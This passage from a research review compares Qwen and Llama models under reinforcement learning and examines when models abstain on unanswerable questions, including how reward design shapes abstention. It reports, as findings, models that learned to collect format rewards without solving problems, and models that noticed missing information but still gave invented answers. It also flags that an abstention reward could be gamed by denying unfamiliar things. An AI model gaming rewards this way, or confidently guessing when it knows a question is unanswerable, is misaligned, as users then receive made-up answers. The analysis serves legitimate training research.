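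This is compatible with the Countdown results. A model might need a certain amount of these habits to start improving but gain little from more, and Qwen2.5-7B already has them. Counting written checks can also miss what a model is doing. Gandhi and colleagues noticed that late in training, Qwen stopped commenting on failed attempts and tried one combination after another until it found the right one.

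Taveekitworachai and colleagues also ran smaller tests on other models. With the instruction to reason first, Llama-3.1-8B's average score rose from 7.6% to 10.3%, while Qwen2.5-3B's fell from 31.9% to 24.5%. With the instruction to plan, both models learned to collect the reward for correct formatting without working on the problem. Qwen2.5-3B is the same base model that did so well on Countdown, so even one model's response to reinforcement learning depends on the task, the prompt and the reward.

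### Changing the pre-training text

Priming with Countdown solutions might only teach a model to play Countdown, so Gandhi and colleagues tried to give Llama the same habits through general mathematical text. They sampled 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web pages, OpenWebMath and FineMath, and found that verification and backtracking were rare even there.

They then built two sets of documents from OpenWebMath, each with 8.3 million tokens, one rich in the four habits and one with almost none. Qwen2.5-32B sorted the documents and rewrote each as a question, a train of thought and an answer. After continued pre-training on the rich set, Llama-3.2-3B did about as well as Qwen in reinforcement learning on Countdown. When trained on the other set, it improved little and behaved much like the original Llama.

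The comparison is unusually well controlled because the two sets match in subject, format and length. A Qwen model wrote both, so Qwen's style alone cannot explain why only one of them worked. However, the sets come from different web pages, and the rewriting instructions for the rich set explicitly asked for the habits. The result also covers only one game. Even so, the amount of text is small. Meta pre-trained Llama 3.1 on about 1.8 million times as many tokens. A gap that so little text can close is unlikely to reflect a deep difference between the families.

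### Preparing Llama on a larger scale

Wang and colleagues worked with ordinary mathematics problems and far more data. In their first reinforcement learning runs, Llama-3.2-3B typically opened with an answer box and then repeated itself until it reached the limit of 4,096 tokens, while Qwen's correct responses grew steadily longer. The researchers then mid-trained the Llama model on 20 billion tokens from each of several data mixtures and repeated the reinforcement learning.

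| Mid-training data | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Web mathematics from FineMath-4plus | Marginal gains, and the repetition continued |
| Web mathematics from MegaMath-Web-Pro | Large gains |
| The same, with 10% short worked solutions | No better than web mathematics alone |
| The same, with 10% long reasoning | Larger gains, then sudden drops in accuracy and very long responses |
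| Short solutions plus 1% instruction data | Better after 200 steps, with steadier lengths |
| Long reasoning plus 1% instruction data | Better after 150 steps, but accuracy still dropped later |

The difference between the two web collections suggests that the form and quality of the mathematics matter more than the amount. The short solutions worked less well than expected at first, possibly because they came from web pages that were not much like the test problems. In later trials, solutions based on benchmarks such as GSM8K and MATH worked better. Some of the benefit of mid-training may therefore come from practising the kind of problem in the test.

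The long reasoning examples include reflection and backtracking, the habits that helped on Countdown, but training on these examples was unstable. Wang and colleagues found two partial remedies. A more detailed prompt telling the model to think before answering prevented the sudden jumps in length, although accuracy still declined late in training. Raising the length limit in stages worked better. Training stayed stable to step 400 with a limit of 2,048 tokens for the first 200 steps, 4,096 until step 320 and 8,192 after that.

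They also found that a model's scores before reinforcement learning don't always predict how well it does afterward. Llama checkpoints with 70 billion and 100 billion tokens of mid-training had similar scores before reinforcement learning, but the 100-billion-token checkpoint did better afterward.

The final recipe trained Llama in two stages. The first used 200 billion tokens, nearly three-quarters of them from a new collection of web mathematics. The second used another 20 billion tokens in one of three versions, with long reasoning, short solutions or a mixture. The first stage raised the 3B model's score on MATH-500 from 7.4% to 22.4%, and the second raised it to between 25.8% and 31.4%. The long-reasoning version scored lowest of the three at that point, but after reinforcement learning it was the best and performed on a par with Qwen2.5-3B.

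This result makes it hard to argue that Llama models are inherently unsuited to reinforcement learning. It doesn't show what Qwen's developers did differently, because different kinds of training could produce the same performance. The larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct cleaned up the main web collection, so most of the new text had not been processed by a Qwen model. But some of the long reasoning came from a dataset distilled from DeepSeek's models, so part of the improvement probably comes from imitating a stronger reasoner.

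### OLMo-2 before and after mid-training

Mao and colleagues compared two checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, one from the end of pre-training, after 3.9 trillion tokens, and one from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. Each checkpoint generated responses to 500 arithmetic word problems and was then trained on both sets of responses with the same random rewards. Any difference in outcome on the same responses must therefore come from the checkpoint being trained. Each row of the table summarises 16 runs.

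| Source of the responses | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before (%) | Best run after (%) | Mean gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | Pre-trained | 2.5 | 9.5 | 0.6 |
| Pre-trained | Mid-trained | 13.5 | 80.0 | 4.5 |
| Mid-trained | Pre-trained | 2.5 | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Mid-trained | Mid-trained | 13.5 | 57.0 | 13.7 |

The evidence for a difference is weaker than the averages suggest. Mao and colleagues planned six statistical tests in advance, and only one result remained significant after correction for multiple testing. In that test, the mid-trained checkpoint changed more than the pre-trained one, for better or worse, when both learned from the pre-trained checkpoint's responses.

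The scoring was also unreliable, because some responses answered the question and then invented another one, and the scoring program could take its number from the invented question. When Mao and colleagues ignored everything after the start of a new question, the pre-trained checkpoint began at 41.5% and the mid-trained one at 14.5%. With this scoring, random rewards still helped the mid-trained checkpoint on average and harmed the pre-trained one, but it is unclear which checkpoint was better at arithmetic to begin with.

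In a wider survey, Mao and colleagues trained 37 OLMo-2 checkpoints with correct rewards and with random ones. They call a model "dormant" when neither reward helps, "receptive" when only correct rewards help, and "autodidactic" when random rewards help too. After 34 billion tokens of pre-training, the mean gains were 0.4 points with correct rewards and 0.5 with random ones. At the end of pre-training, they were 79.5 points with correct rewards and 4.3 with random ones. After five billion tokens of mid-training, the mean gain with random rewards was 26.8 points.

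The third stage was unstable. Across the twelve mid-training checkpoints, the mean effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and the gain exceeded 10 points at only three checkpoints. At the last checkpoint, random rewards lowered accuracy by almost 7 points on average. All 15 mid-training runs that ended above 50% fell below 50% when the scorer required the answer format specified in the prompt.

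Correct rewards worked much more consistently. At eleven of the twelve mid-training checkpoints, every run that used them finished at 95.5% or higher, compared with 61.5% to 90.5% at the end of pre-training. This result matters more for abstention training, which also uses informative rewards. However, OLMo-2's mid-training data included problems in the style of GSM8K, the benchmark that the test problems imitate, so the improvement could reflect practice on such problems as well as a general readiness to learn.

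A checkpoint's readiness for reinforcement learning also varied by task. After 462 billion tokens of pre-training, OLMo-2 trained with correct rewards reached 97.5% on questions about invented people and cities, but no more than 8.5% on arithmetic. On programming, correct rewards brought consistent gains only at mid-training checkpoints. A checkpoint's response to training in mathematics is therefore a poor guide to how it would respond to training in abstention.

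Mao and colleagues also tried random rewards on two released base models, again with random tokens in place of the question. Over eight runs, Qwen2.5-7B rose by an average of 6.6 points, with four runs gaining more than 10, while Llama-3.1-8B fell by an average of 8.9 points. One Llama run rose from 25.5% to 64%, but three fell to 3% or less. When the researchers also removed the mathematics instruction, no run of either model gained more than 10 points. These results are only weak evidence of a difference between the families because there were few runs, and the experiment didn't change either model's earlier training.

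In *Echo Chamber* (2025), which Mao and colleagues cite, Zhao and colleagues ran controlled experiments that varied the pre-training data and the size of the model. They found that later training amplified patterns from pre-training. This agrees with the Countdown and mid-training results, and raises the question of which patterns lead to abstention.

### Verifying an answer and recognising that none exists

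None of the papers on these experiments reports how often a model abstained. Gandhi et al., Cai et al., Wang et al. and Mao et al. all scored models on whether their answers were correct, and their rewards never favoured saying that a problem has no answer.

Verification can help a model solve problems without helping it recognise unsolvable ones, because after a failed check the model may either try again or conclude that no attempt can succeed. Suppose a Countdown puzzle gives the numbers 2 and 3 and a target of 7. A model tries 2 + 3, sees that 5 is not 7, and moves on to 2 × 3. Each check rules out only one candidate, so to conclude that the puzzle has no solution, the model must know that it has covered every combination.

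This is easy with two numbers, because they can produce only six different results. Four numbers allow up to 7,680 expressions, far too many to write out in the 1,024 tokens that Gandhi and colleagues allowed for a response. Sometimes a short argument is enough. For example, no combination of 1, 1 and 1 exceeds 3, so a target of 50 can't be reached. Finding such an argument is a different skill from testing candidates one by one.

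The training also favoured trying again. In the Countdown experiment, Gandhi and colleagues drew the numbers and targets at random, which can produce impossible puzzles unless they are filtered out. A response that correctly declared a puzzle impossible could earn only the format bonus of 0.1, the same as a wrong answer.

In Cai and colleagues' priming examples, the reasoning returns to the last valid choice after every wrong turn and continues along the correct solution, so no search ends in failure. A model trained on these examples could learn that success always follows a failed check, and abstain less often as a result. If so, training a model to backtrack better could make it worse at abstaining.

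Checking an answer can give false reassurance when a problem has several possible answers. In the shortened blackboard problem, the model that assumed a list of 18 numbers answered 37. A check would have confirmed this answer, because the numbers from 27 to 44, without 37, average 35 7/17. The answers 7, 21 and 40 pass the same kind of check with other lists. To see that the problem has no single answer, a model must look for a second answer after the first one has passed.

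The same is true of the question about Ana and the violinists. A model that tests only whether Ana could be a violinist finds no contradiction, so it also has to test whether she might not be one. Backtracking could help if a model used it after a success as well as a failure, but a reward for one correct answer does not encourage it to keep looking.

Missing knowledge is even further removed, because if a model doesn't know when a railway station opened, nothing in the question lets it check a guess. Gandhi and colleagues list identifying what one does and doesn't know as a separate behaviour that future work should examine.

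Changes to earlier training could still affect abstention indirectly. A model that writes out its assumptions may more often remark that a needed number is missing, and a reward for abstaining could make such remarks more common. Instruction data may have a more direct effect. It made up 10% of the second stage of Wang and colleagues' recipe and included conversations with chatbots. Some of these conversations probably contain replies that decline a request or ask for missing information. The resulting models may therefore differ from the original Llama in how readily they abstain, as well as in mathematics.

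Countdown would suit a direct test, because a program can find the impossible puzzles by trying every expression. Researchers could start with the two Llama models from the OpenWebMath experiment and add a third, trained on documents whose reasoning ends by showing that a problem cannot be solved. All three would then train on a mixture of possible and impossible puzzles, with a reward for correctly identifying the impossible ones. If the model with the four habits learned to abstain much better than the control, verification would carry over to abstention. If only the third model did, a model would need to learn abstention separately before reinforcement learning, and a Llama model could catch up with Qwen at solving problems without matching it at recognising impossible ones.

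## Released models before and after reasoning training

Several released models exist in versions with and without reasoning training. In both the Llama and the Qwen family, the version trained to reason tends to abstain less. These results are mostly the opposite of what we would expect if written reasoning taught a model to notice that a problem has no answer, though the comparison is only a rough test.

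### How AbstentionBench measures abstention

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions in total and sorts the cases that call for abstention into six kinds.

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? |
| False premise | When did George Orwell write *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*? |
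| Outdated information | What is the current audience score of a television series? |
| Subjective | Who is the most innovative inventor alive? |
| Underspecified context | What happens at a university every February, given a passage about other months? |
| Underspecified intent | When did "we" last miss a basketball tournament, with no team named? |

The shortened blackboard problem would count as underspecified context. Kirichenko and colleagues made similar questions from three mathematics and science benchmarks by deleting everything before the final question. They also included UMWP, a set of altered word problems.

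Llama 3.1 8B Instruct classifies each response as an abstention or not. "I don't know", a request for clarification and a correction of a false premise all count as abstentions. The main score is the refusal rate, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains (the paper calls it recall).

The researchers checked the judge by labelling 300 responses by hand, using half to refine it and the other half to test it. In the test, the judge matched the hand labels 88% of the time and caught 83% of the real abstentions. The 300 responses came from Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o, which are not reasoning models, and covered only the general datasets. The judge's accuracy could differ for reasoning models answering mathematics questions.

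### One Llama pair and one Qwen pair

The benchmark includes two reasoning models along with the instruction-tuned models that they came from. All four date from 2024 or early 2025.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| s1.1 32B (from Qwen2.5 32B Instruct) | 0.80 | 0.43 |

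The Llama model lost 20 points and the Qwen model lost 28. Different groups trained the two models on different data, so the larger loss doesn't show that Qwen is more fragile. Neither result directly measures the effect of reinforcement learning, because both models learned to reason by imitating written traces. The Llama model's traces came from DeepSeek's much larger R1.

One of s1.1's responses shows how the failure happens. The question is how fast the top of a ladder is sliding down when it is 3 metres above the ground, and the benchmark has removed the rest of the problem. In its reasoning, s1.1 writes several times that the ladder's length is missing. It then tries lengths of 5 and 6 metres, works backwards from the multiple-choice options, and answers 6√2 metres per second.

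Traces in which every problem has an answer may teach a model to keep going in this way, like the backtracking examples of Cai and colleagues. Kirichenko and colleagues offer the related explanation that rewards for correctness favour definite and confident responses. But the comparison doesn't rule out a simpler explanation. Fine-tuning on any narrow set of data can weaken the effects of earlier training, including whatever taught the instruction-tuned model to decline.

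The test procedure may also contribute. Kirichenko and colleagues allowed the reasoning models about 4,000 tokens of thought, then ended the reasoning and inserted the words "Final Answer" before letting the model continue. This cue invites an answer, and the instruction-tuned models did not receive it. When the researchers raised s1.1's limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy improved, but its refusal rate fell on UMWP and didn't rise on the shortened GSM8K problems. This suggests that cutting the reasoning short isn't the main problem. The cue was present at every limit, so its effect remains unknown.

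### Abstention across the stages of post-training

The effect of reinforcement learning itself is easier to see in Tülu 3, a series of models that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1. The institute released a checkpoint after each stage of post-training: supervised fine-tuning on example responses, then DPO, then RLVR on mathematics and on instructions that a program can check. Kirichenko and colleagues tested all of these checkpoints.

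| Stage | 8B accuracy | 8B refusal rate | 70B accuracy | 70B refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| DPO | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| RLVR | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.66 |

RLVR lowered Tülu's refusal rate by two points at 8B and one point at 70B. Kirichenko and colleagues describe this as a degradation, but errors by the judge could produce a change that small. Training the Llama and Qwen models in the matched pairs to imitate reasoning traces lowered the rate by at least ten times as much. Other reinforcement learning can be more harmful than Tülu's. Shi and colleagues found that refusals fell steeply after training on solvable mathematics.

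The averages also don't show a decline on questions with underspecified contexts, the kind most like the blackboard problem. The 8B model's abstention on these questions dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning, while its abstention on other kinds tended to improve. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that Tülu's fine-tuning data contains few questions with missing context. The data does include the training portion of CoCoNot, one of the datasets in the benchmark, so some of the improvement on other kinds may come from training on similar questions.

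Tülu also shows that the refusal rate depends heavily on who does the instruction tuning. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has a refusal rate of 0.66, compared with 0.51 for the final Tülu model built on the same base. That 15-point difference within one family is three times the difference between Qwen2.5 32B Instruct and Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The benchmark doesn't include a similar series of checkpoints for Qwen.

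### Recognising, saying and reasoning at length

The ladder response suggests that a model's prior for abstention has at least three parts: whether it recognises that a question has no answer, how likely it is to say so in its final response, and how long it tends to reason. Longer reasoning gives the model more chances both to spot a gap and to fill it with an assumption. Training on reasoning traces could strengthen recognition and still lower the refusal rate, if it also made the model less likely to stop.

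In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure recognition separately. They tested three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, one based on Llama and two on Qwen, along with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The questions came from Shi and colleagues' Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM) dataset. They prompted the models to make no extra assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information.

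To look for recognition inside the models, Liu and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. For an activation vector x, recorded at one token and one layer, the probe calculates

$$p = \sigma(\theta \cdot x)$$

where θ is a set of learned weights and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The number is the estimated probability that the question is unanswerable. The researchers trained a probe for each layer on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems and kept the layer that worked best on 200 further pairs. At each point in a model's reasoning, they averaged the estimates for all tokens up to then. Accuracy rose as the reasoning went on, and for most of the models it passed 80% by the end.

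The models abstained far less often than one might expect from the probes' accuracy. The last column of the table gives the refusal rate after an intervention that uses the probe.

| Model | Refusal rate on SUM (%) | Refusal rate on UMWP (%) | SUM with intervention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9 | 30.7 | 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1 | 47.7 | 73.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0 | 49.7 | 74.3 |
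| Qwen3-8B | 47.2 | 80.0 | 75.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2 | 82.3 | 78.2 |

An accurate probe doesn't prove that a model "knows" a problem is unsolvable. Late in its reasoning, the model may already have written that something is missing, and the probe may just pick up traces of that text. The probe is also trained on the correct labels, so its accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) has the same limitation, because it trains its probe on whether each problem is actually solvable and treats the result as the model's belief.

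Liu and colleagues also gathered behavioural evidence by interrupting the reasoning of models that had failed to abstain and asking for an immediate answer. In more than half of the responses that had run out of tokens, the model could correctly answer "I don't know" at one of these interruptions. The models could often explain what was wrong with the problem as well, though the request for an explanation already stated that it was unanswerable.

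When the probe's estimate crossed a threshold, the researchers inserted an instruction not to guess and encouraged the model to finish early. Refusal rates rose in all five models, and accuracy on answerable problems changed by less than three points. This is the best evidence that the models could recognize unanswerable problems before they acted on that recognition. Part of the rise in refusals comes from the wording of the instruction, which warns that the question may lack information.

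Both families therefore show a gap between recognising that a question is unanswerable and saying so. It is harder to tell whether the gap is wider in Llama. The fairest comparison is between R1-Distill-Llama-8B and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which are similar in size and learned from the same teacher. Their refusal rates on SUM differ by only four points, which could be chance with 284 unanswerable questions. On UMWP they differ by 17 points, but the Qwen model is also much better at solving its answerable problems (90% against 78%), and DeepSeek built it on the specialised Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Qwen3-8B's refusal rate on SUM is 26 points higher than R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's, so a newer generation of Qwen made more difference than the change of family.

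A model that fails to refuse doesn't always give a false answer. On SUM, 55% of R1-Distill-Llama-8B's responses and 54% of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's reached the 10,000-token limit without a conclusion, while 28% and 25% gave an invented answer. AbstentionBench's procedure would have forced an answer in the responses that reached the limit.

Two papers also distinguish between recognizing that a problem can't be answered and stating it. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) looks for one direction in a model's activations that tracks whether a problem is solvable and another that tracks whether the model will state that it is unsolvable. It varies the prompt, for instance by adding that the problem is very likely unsolvable, and counts how often each signal flips without the other. Its models include a distilled Llama and two Qwen thinking models. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap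 in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) finds that leading models abstain on only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions with missing information, and that models often detect during reasoning that information is missing but answer anyway.

### Does longer reasoning help?

*Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) reports that a missing premise makes reasoning models write two to four times as much as they do for well-defined questions. They often identify the problem early, but then repeatedly return to the question and generate guesses about what the user meant. Models without reasoning training write less and identify the missing premise sooner.

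*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in newer models. It compared reasoning and instruction-tuned versions of six models, including Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 8B, on samples from AbstentionBench and a set of incomplete school mathematics problems. The instruction-tuned models were better at abstaining than at answering, and the reverse was true of the reasoning models. On unanswerable questions, the reasoning models identified what was missing within about the first quarter of their reasoning.

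Tsvilodub and colleagues attribute this reversal to reasoning training, but they measure the gap between success at answering and success at abstaining, which also widens when a model only gets better at answering. Their Llama pair is only loosely matched, because DeepSeek built R1-Distill-Llama-8B on the Llama 3.1 8B base model, not the Instruct version.

Some newer models let users turn thinking before an answer on or off without changing the weights, which separates the effect of reasoning at length from the effect of having trained on it. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 13 such models, nine of them from Qwen, on questions about the video game Minecraft. The 300 unanswerable questions concern features that the game's wiki documented only after March 2025, such as the protection that copper horse armor gives. The models had no help in one condition and five passages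 from an older copy of the wiki in another. The table shows the percentage of questions that a selection of the models refused.

| Model | No passages, thinking off | No passages, thinking on | Passages, thinking off | Passages, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 23.0 | 22.2 | 35.0 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40.3 | 15.6 | 52.0 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 21.0 | 10.5 | 52.3 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 41.7 | 21.7 | 51.7 | 58.0 |
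| Qwen3.5 27B | 2.3 | 0.5 | 36.0 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 3.1 | 3.0 | 41.7 | 32.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.7 | no switch | 73.7 | no switch |

Without passages, thinking significantly lowered the refusal rate of eight of the 13 models and raised it for none. With passages, it helped most Qwen3 models and hurt the Qwen3.5 models. A plausible reason for the Qwen3 result is that a model given passages can use the extra reasoning to check whether they contain the answer, while without passages more reasoning mostly produces more guesses.

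The size of the effect depends on what counts as abstaining. Many of the lost abstentions became denials that copper horse armor exists. Thakur and colleagues score a denial as a failure because the model has no grounds for it, whereas AbstentionBench's judge would probably accept many of them as corrections of a false premise. When Thakur and colleagues counted denials as abstentions, their finding about thinking no longer held in the same form. A reward for abstention also needs to specify whether denials count, because if they do, a model could learn to earn the reward by denying the existence of whatever it doesn't recognise.

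*Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) found that Qwen's thinking mode made the model slightly but consistently less likely to abstain on medical questions when the test offered abstention as an option. The large falls in abstention in *DeclineCraft* may therefore be specific to questions about things the model has never encountered.

Newer models don't reliably abstain more. Across the 27 models in *DeclineCraft*, refusal rates when models were given passages were not significantly related to release date or size. Qwen3.5 27B answers more questions correctly than any Qwen3 model in the test, but abstains less than most of them.

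The Llama reasoning models in these studies are all distilled from DeepSeek's rather than trained to reason by Meta, so comparing them with the Qwen team's own reasoning models doesn't isolate the effect of the model family. Which family abstains more also depends on the test. With thinking off and no passages, Qwen3 14B abstains more than twice as often as Llama 3.3 70B. When both have the passages, Llama abstains more often than any Qwen model in the study.

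## How the starting rate of abstention limits what training can do

Released models abstain on anywhere from under 1% to more than 70% of unanswerable questions, depending on the model, the test and the prompt. Reinforcement learning can only reward abstentions that the model produces, so when the starting rate is very low, there is almost nothing to reward. At higher rates, the outcome depends on how the reward scores abstentions relative to right and wrong answers.

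### How often a group contains an abstention

Suppose a model abstains on an unanswerable question with probability a. A group of G responses contains at least one abstention with probability

$$1-(1-a)^G$$

When responses are sampled in groups of eight, a model that abstains 1% of the time produces at least one abstention in about 8% of groups. A model that abstains 15% of the time does so in about 73%. In the other 92% of its groups, the first model gets no direct reward for abstaining, so it learns to abstain much more slowly at first than the second, even with the same questions and reward. If a model abstains 99% of the time, about 92% of its groups consist entirely of abstentions, and those groups have no effect on training either.

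Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how many successful groups a training run needs. They trained small language models from scratch on text games. In one example, a key opens most chests, though it sometimes fails by chance. A few chests open only with a hammer, so the player should switch tools after the key fails two or three times. They controlled how often the training games showed this switch, and therefore how often a model tried it before reinforcement learning. The task resembles abstention because the model has to give up a habit that usually works.

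The expected number of groups in which at least one attempt would switch and win, calculated for each starting model, predicted which of 400 runs would learn to switch. A run had a one in ten chance of learning to switch with about 10 such groups, an even chance with 35, and a nine in ten chance with 80. Most runs learned to switch on every kind of obstacle or on none. In one set of 210 runs with nine kinds of obstacle, 138 learned it on none and 53 on all nine. In one run, the model never tried the hammer on one kind of obstacle during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. A rewarded habit can therefore spread to questions where the model never showed it, which would help abstention too.

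The number of groups mattered more than the number of responses. With 102,400 responses in groups of 4, nine of ten runs learned to switch, but with the same number in groups of 256, only one did. When the switch was too rare, training made it even rarer, because the key kept earning rewards. But this limit depended on the amount of training. At a starting rate where no run had succeeded, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch after four or eight times as much training.

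If training samples one group of eight answers for each of 1,000 unanswerable questions, a model that abstains 1% of the time will produce about 77 groups with an abstention, and one that abstains 0.1% of the time will produce about 8. The threshold of 35 groups won't carry over exactly, since Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' models had at most 85 million parameters and even a lower learning rate doubled or tripled the number of groups needed. Still, two models with low but different starting rates could end up at opposite extremes after the same training. Two runs of the same model could also do this near the threshold, so a difference between one Qwen run and one Llama run could be due to luck rather than model family.

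### What the prompt changes

The easiest way to raise the starting rate is to mention abstention in the prompt. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models to abstain using a prompt that included the instruction "If you are uncertain or don't know the answer, answer 'I don't know'." The prompt also gave "I don't know" as an example of a correctly formatted answer. They left out both the instruction and the example when they trained the models only for accuracy.

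Offering abstention in the prompt can have a large effect. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B answered 91% of the questions it was able to answer when the prompt didn't mention abstention, and 51% when the prompt offered it. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B almost always answered the questions it knew, even when offered abstention. Both models belong to the same generation of Qwen, so their starting rates depend on size as well as family.

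Qwen and Llama models may respond differently to the same instruction, so a fair comparison needs each model's starting abstention rate under the exact prompt used in training.

### What a base model must already contain

*The Coverage Principle* (2025) gives a more general, theoretical version of the sampling argument. It argues that post-training can succeed if and only if the pre-trained model gives enough total probability to good responses. The paper calls this total "coverage", a word that research on abstention uses for the share of questions a model answers. A model's average error at predicting the next token can be a poor guide to coverage in the paper's sense. Two base models could therefore predict text equally well and still differ in how readily they learn to abstain.

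*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) distinguishes responses that a base model rarely gives from those that training effectively can't reach. If the starting probability is small but still well above that of random text, the amount of training needed stays manageable. If the model does hardly better than random text, the training needed may grow exponentially. This is a worst-case result, and it probably doesn't describe abstention. Because "I don't know" is short and common in ordinary writing, few models can make it that unlikely. The more likely problem in practice is that a model abstains once in a thousand responses when the training budget is only enough for a starting rate of one in a hundred.

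A model may also have all the necessary skills without ever combining them. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) separates the ability to do each step of a solution from the probability of producing the whole solution. In tests with three small language models on synthetic tasks, some checkpoints could do every step reliably but gained nothing from reinforcement learning, because they never sampled a complete solution. A modest number of worked examples that combined the steps made large gains possible. The reasoning models that notice a missing number and then guess it seem similar. They can identify the gap and they can write "I don't know", but they seldom do one after the other. A few examples that do both might help such a model more than further training in spotting gaps.

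*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) found the same dependence on earlier examples in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The researchers trained versions of the model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forward, working backward, or choosing randomly between the two, then used reinforcement learning on harder puzzles. The versions taught one method levelled off at about 60% and 50%. The version taught both reached at least 95%, mainly by learning which method suited which puzzle. The researchers saw no new method emerge. If abstention works like another method, reinforcement learning can teach a model when to abstain, but only if earlier training has taught it how.

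Earlier training can also remove a response. When Clay and colleagues fine-tuned four Qwen models to avoid the film quotation, none of them produced it in 10,000 samples, and their rate of producing it stayed at zero when it was later rewarded. Developers who first train a model only on solvable problems, which discourages abstention, could face the same difficulty if they later add a reward for abstaining.

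### Which way the reward pushes

Once a group contains abstentions, the reward determines whether they become more common. For example, a group of eight responses to a question might contain one correct answer, five wrong answers and two abstentions. For this group, the table compares the usual binary reward of 1 or 0 with a ternary reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer.

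| Response | Number | Binary reward | Advantage | Ternary reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | +2.65 | +1 | +2.12 |
| Wrong | 5 | 0 | −0.38 | −1 | −0.71 |
| Abstains | 2 | 0 | −0.38 | 0 | +0.71 |

Under the ternary reward, the mean is (1 − 5)/8 = −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.71. Abstaining scores 0.5 above the mean, so its advantage is 0.5/0.71, or +0.71. Under the binary reward, an abstention gets the same score as a wrong answer.

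The ternary reward doesn't always favour abstention. *TIAR* (2026), a paper on training models to abstain, writes the mean as

$$\bar R=\frac{n_c-n_w}{G}$$

where n_c and n_w are the numbers of correct and wrong answers. Abstaining scores 0, so it gains when wrong answers outnumber correct ones and loses when they don't. If four of the eight responses were correct, two wrong and two abstaining, the mean would be +0.25 and each abstention would have an advantage of about −0.30. The same reward can therefore teach one model to abstain on a question and another to answer it. On an unanswerable question, no answer is correct, so every group that mixes answers and abstentions favours abstaining.

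A higher reward for abstaining reduces the advantage of correct answers. If abstentions in the first example earned 0.5 instead of 0, the mean reward would rise to −0.375 and the advantage of the single correct answer would fall from +2.12 to about +1.68. *TIAR* warns of this effect on hard questions, where correct answers are rare and the model most needs to learn from them.

### The threshold for answering

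The reward also implies how confident a model should be before it answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer costs a penalty λ, and abstaining earns 0. If the model is right with probability q, answering earns on average

$$q-\lambda(1-q)=(1+\lambda)q-\lambda$$

Answering is better than abstaining when q, the model's chance of being right, is greater than λ/(1 + λ), where λ is the penalty for a wrong answer. Under the ternary reward, λ is 1 and the threshold is 0.5. A penalty of 4.5 raises it to about 0.82. Under the binary reward, λ is 0, so answering is better whenever the model has any chance of being right.

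The formula describes the best policy, which training may not find. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on factual questions with rewards of +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, and varied the reward for abstaining. When abstaining also earned −1, the model kept answering nearly everything. At −0.9, the best policy would still answer any question on which the model had more than a 5% chance of being right. Instead, the share of questions the model answered dropped abruptly, and raising the reward for abstaining further changed that share little.

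The way GRPO scales rewards is a likely reason, since it can give a small change in reward a large effect on training. Zhang and colleagues used groups of five. In a group with four wrong answers and one abstention, dividing by the standard deviation gives the abstention an advantage of +2.0, whether it earned −0.9 or 0. In a group with one correct answer, three wrong ones and one abstention, a reward of −0.9 gives the abstention an advantage of only about −0.4. If the model gets a question right one time in five and one of the five responses abstains, the other four are all wrong about 41% of the time. Averaged over the possible outcomes, the abstention still has an advantage of about +0.5, although the model's accuracy is four times the threshold.

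### Why a model may stop answering altogether

Che and colleagues identify a more serious failure, in which a model learns to abstain even on questions it would get right. They treat the choice between answering and abstaining as a gate. The model has an internal score v for each question and answers with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). Training changes v, and the strength of the reward's effect on it is

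$$p(1-p)\,[(1+\lambda)q-\lambda]$$

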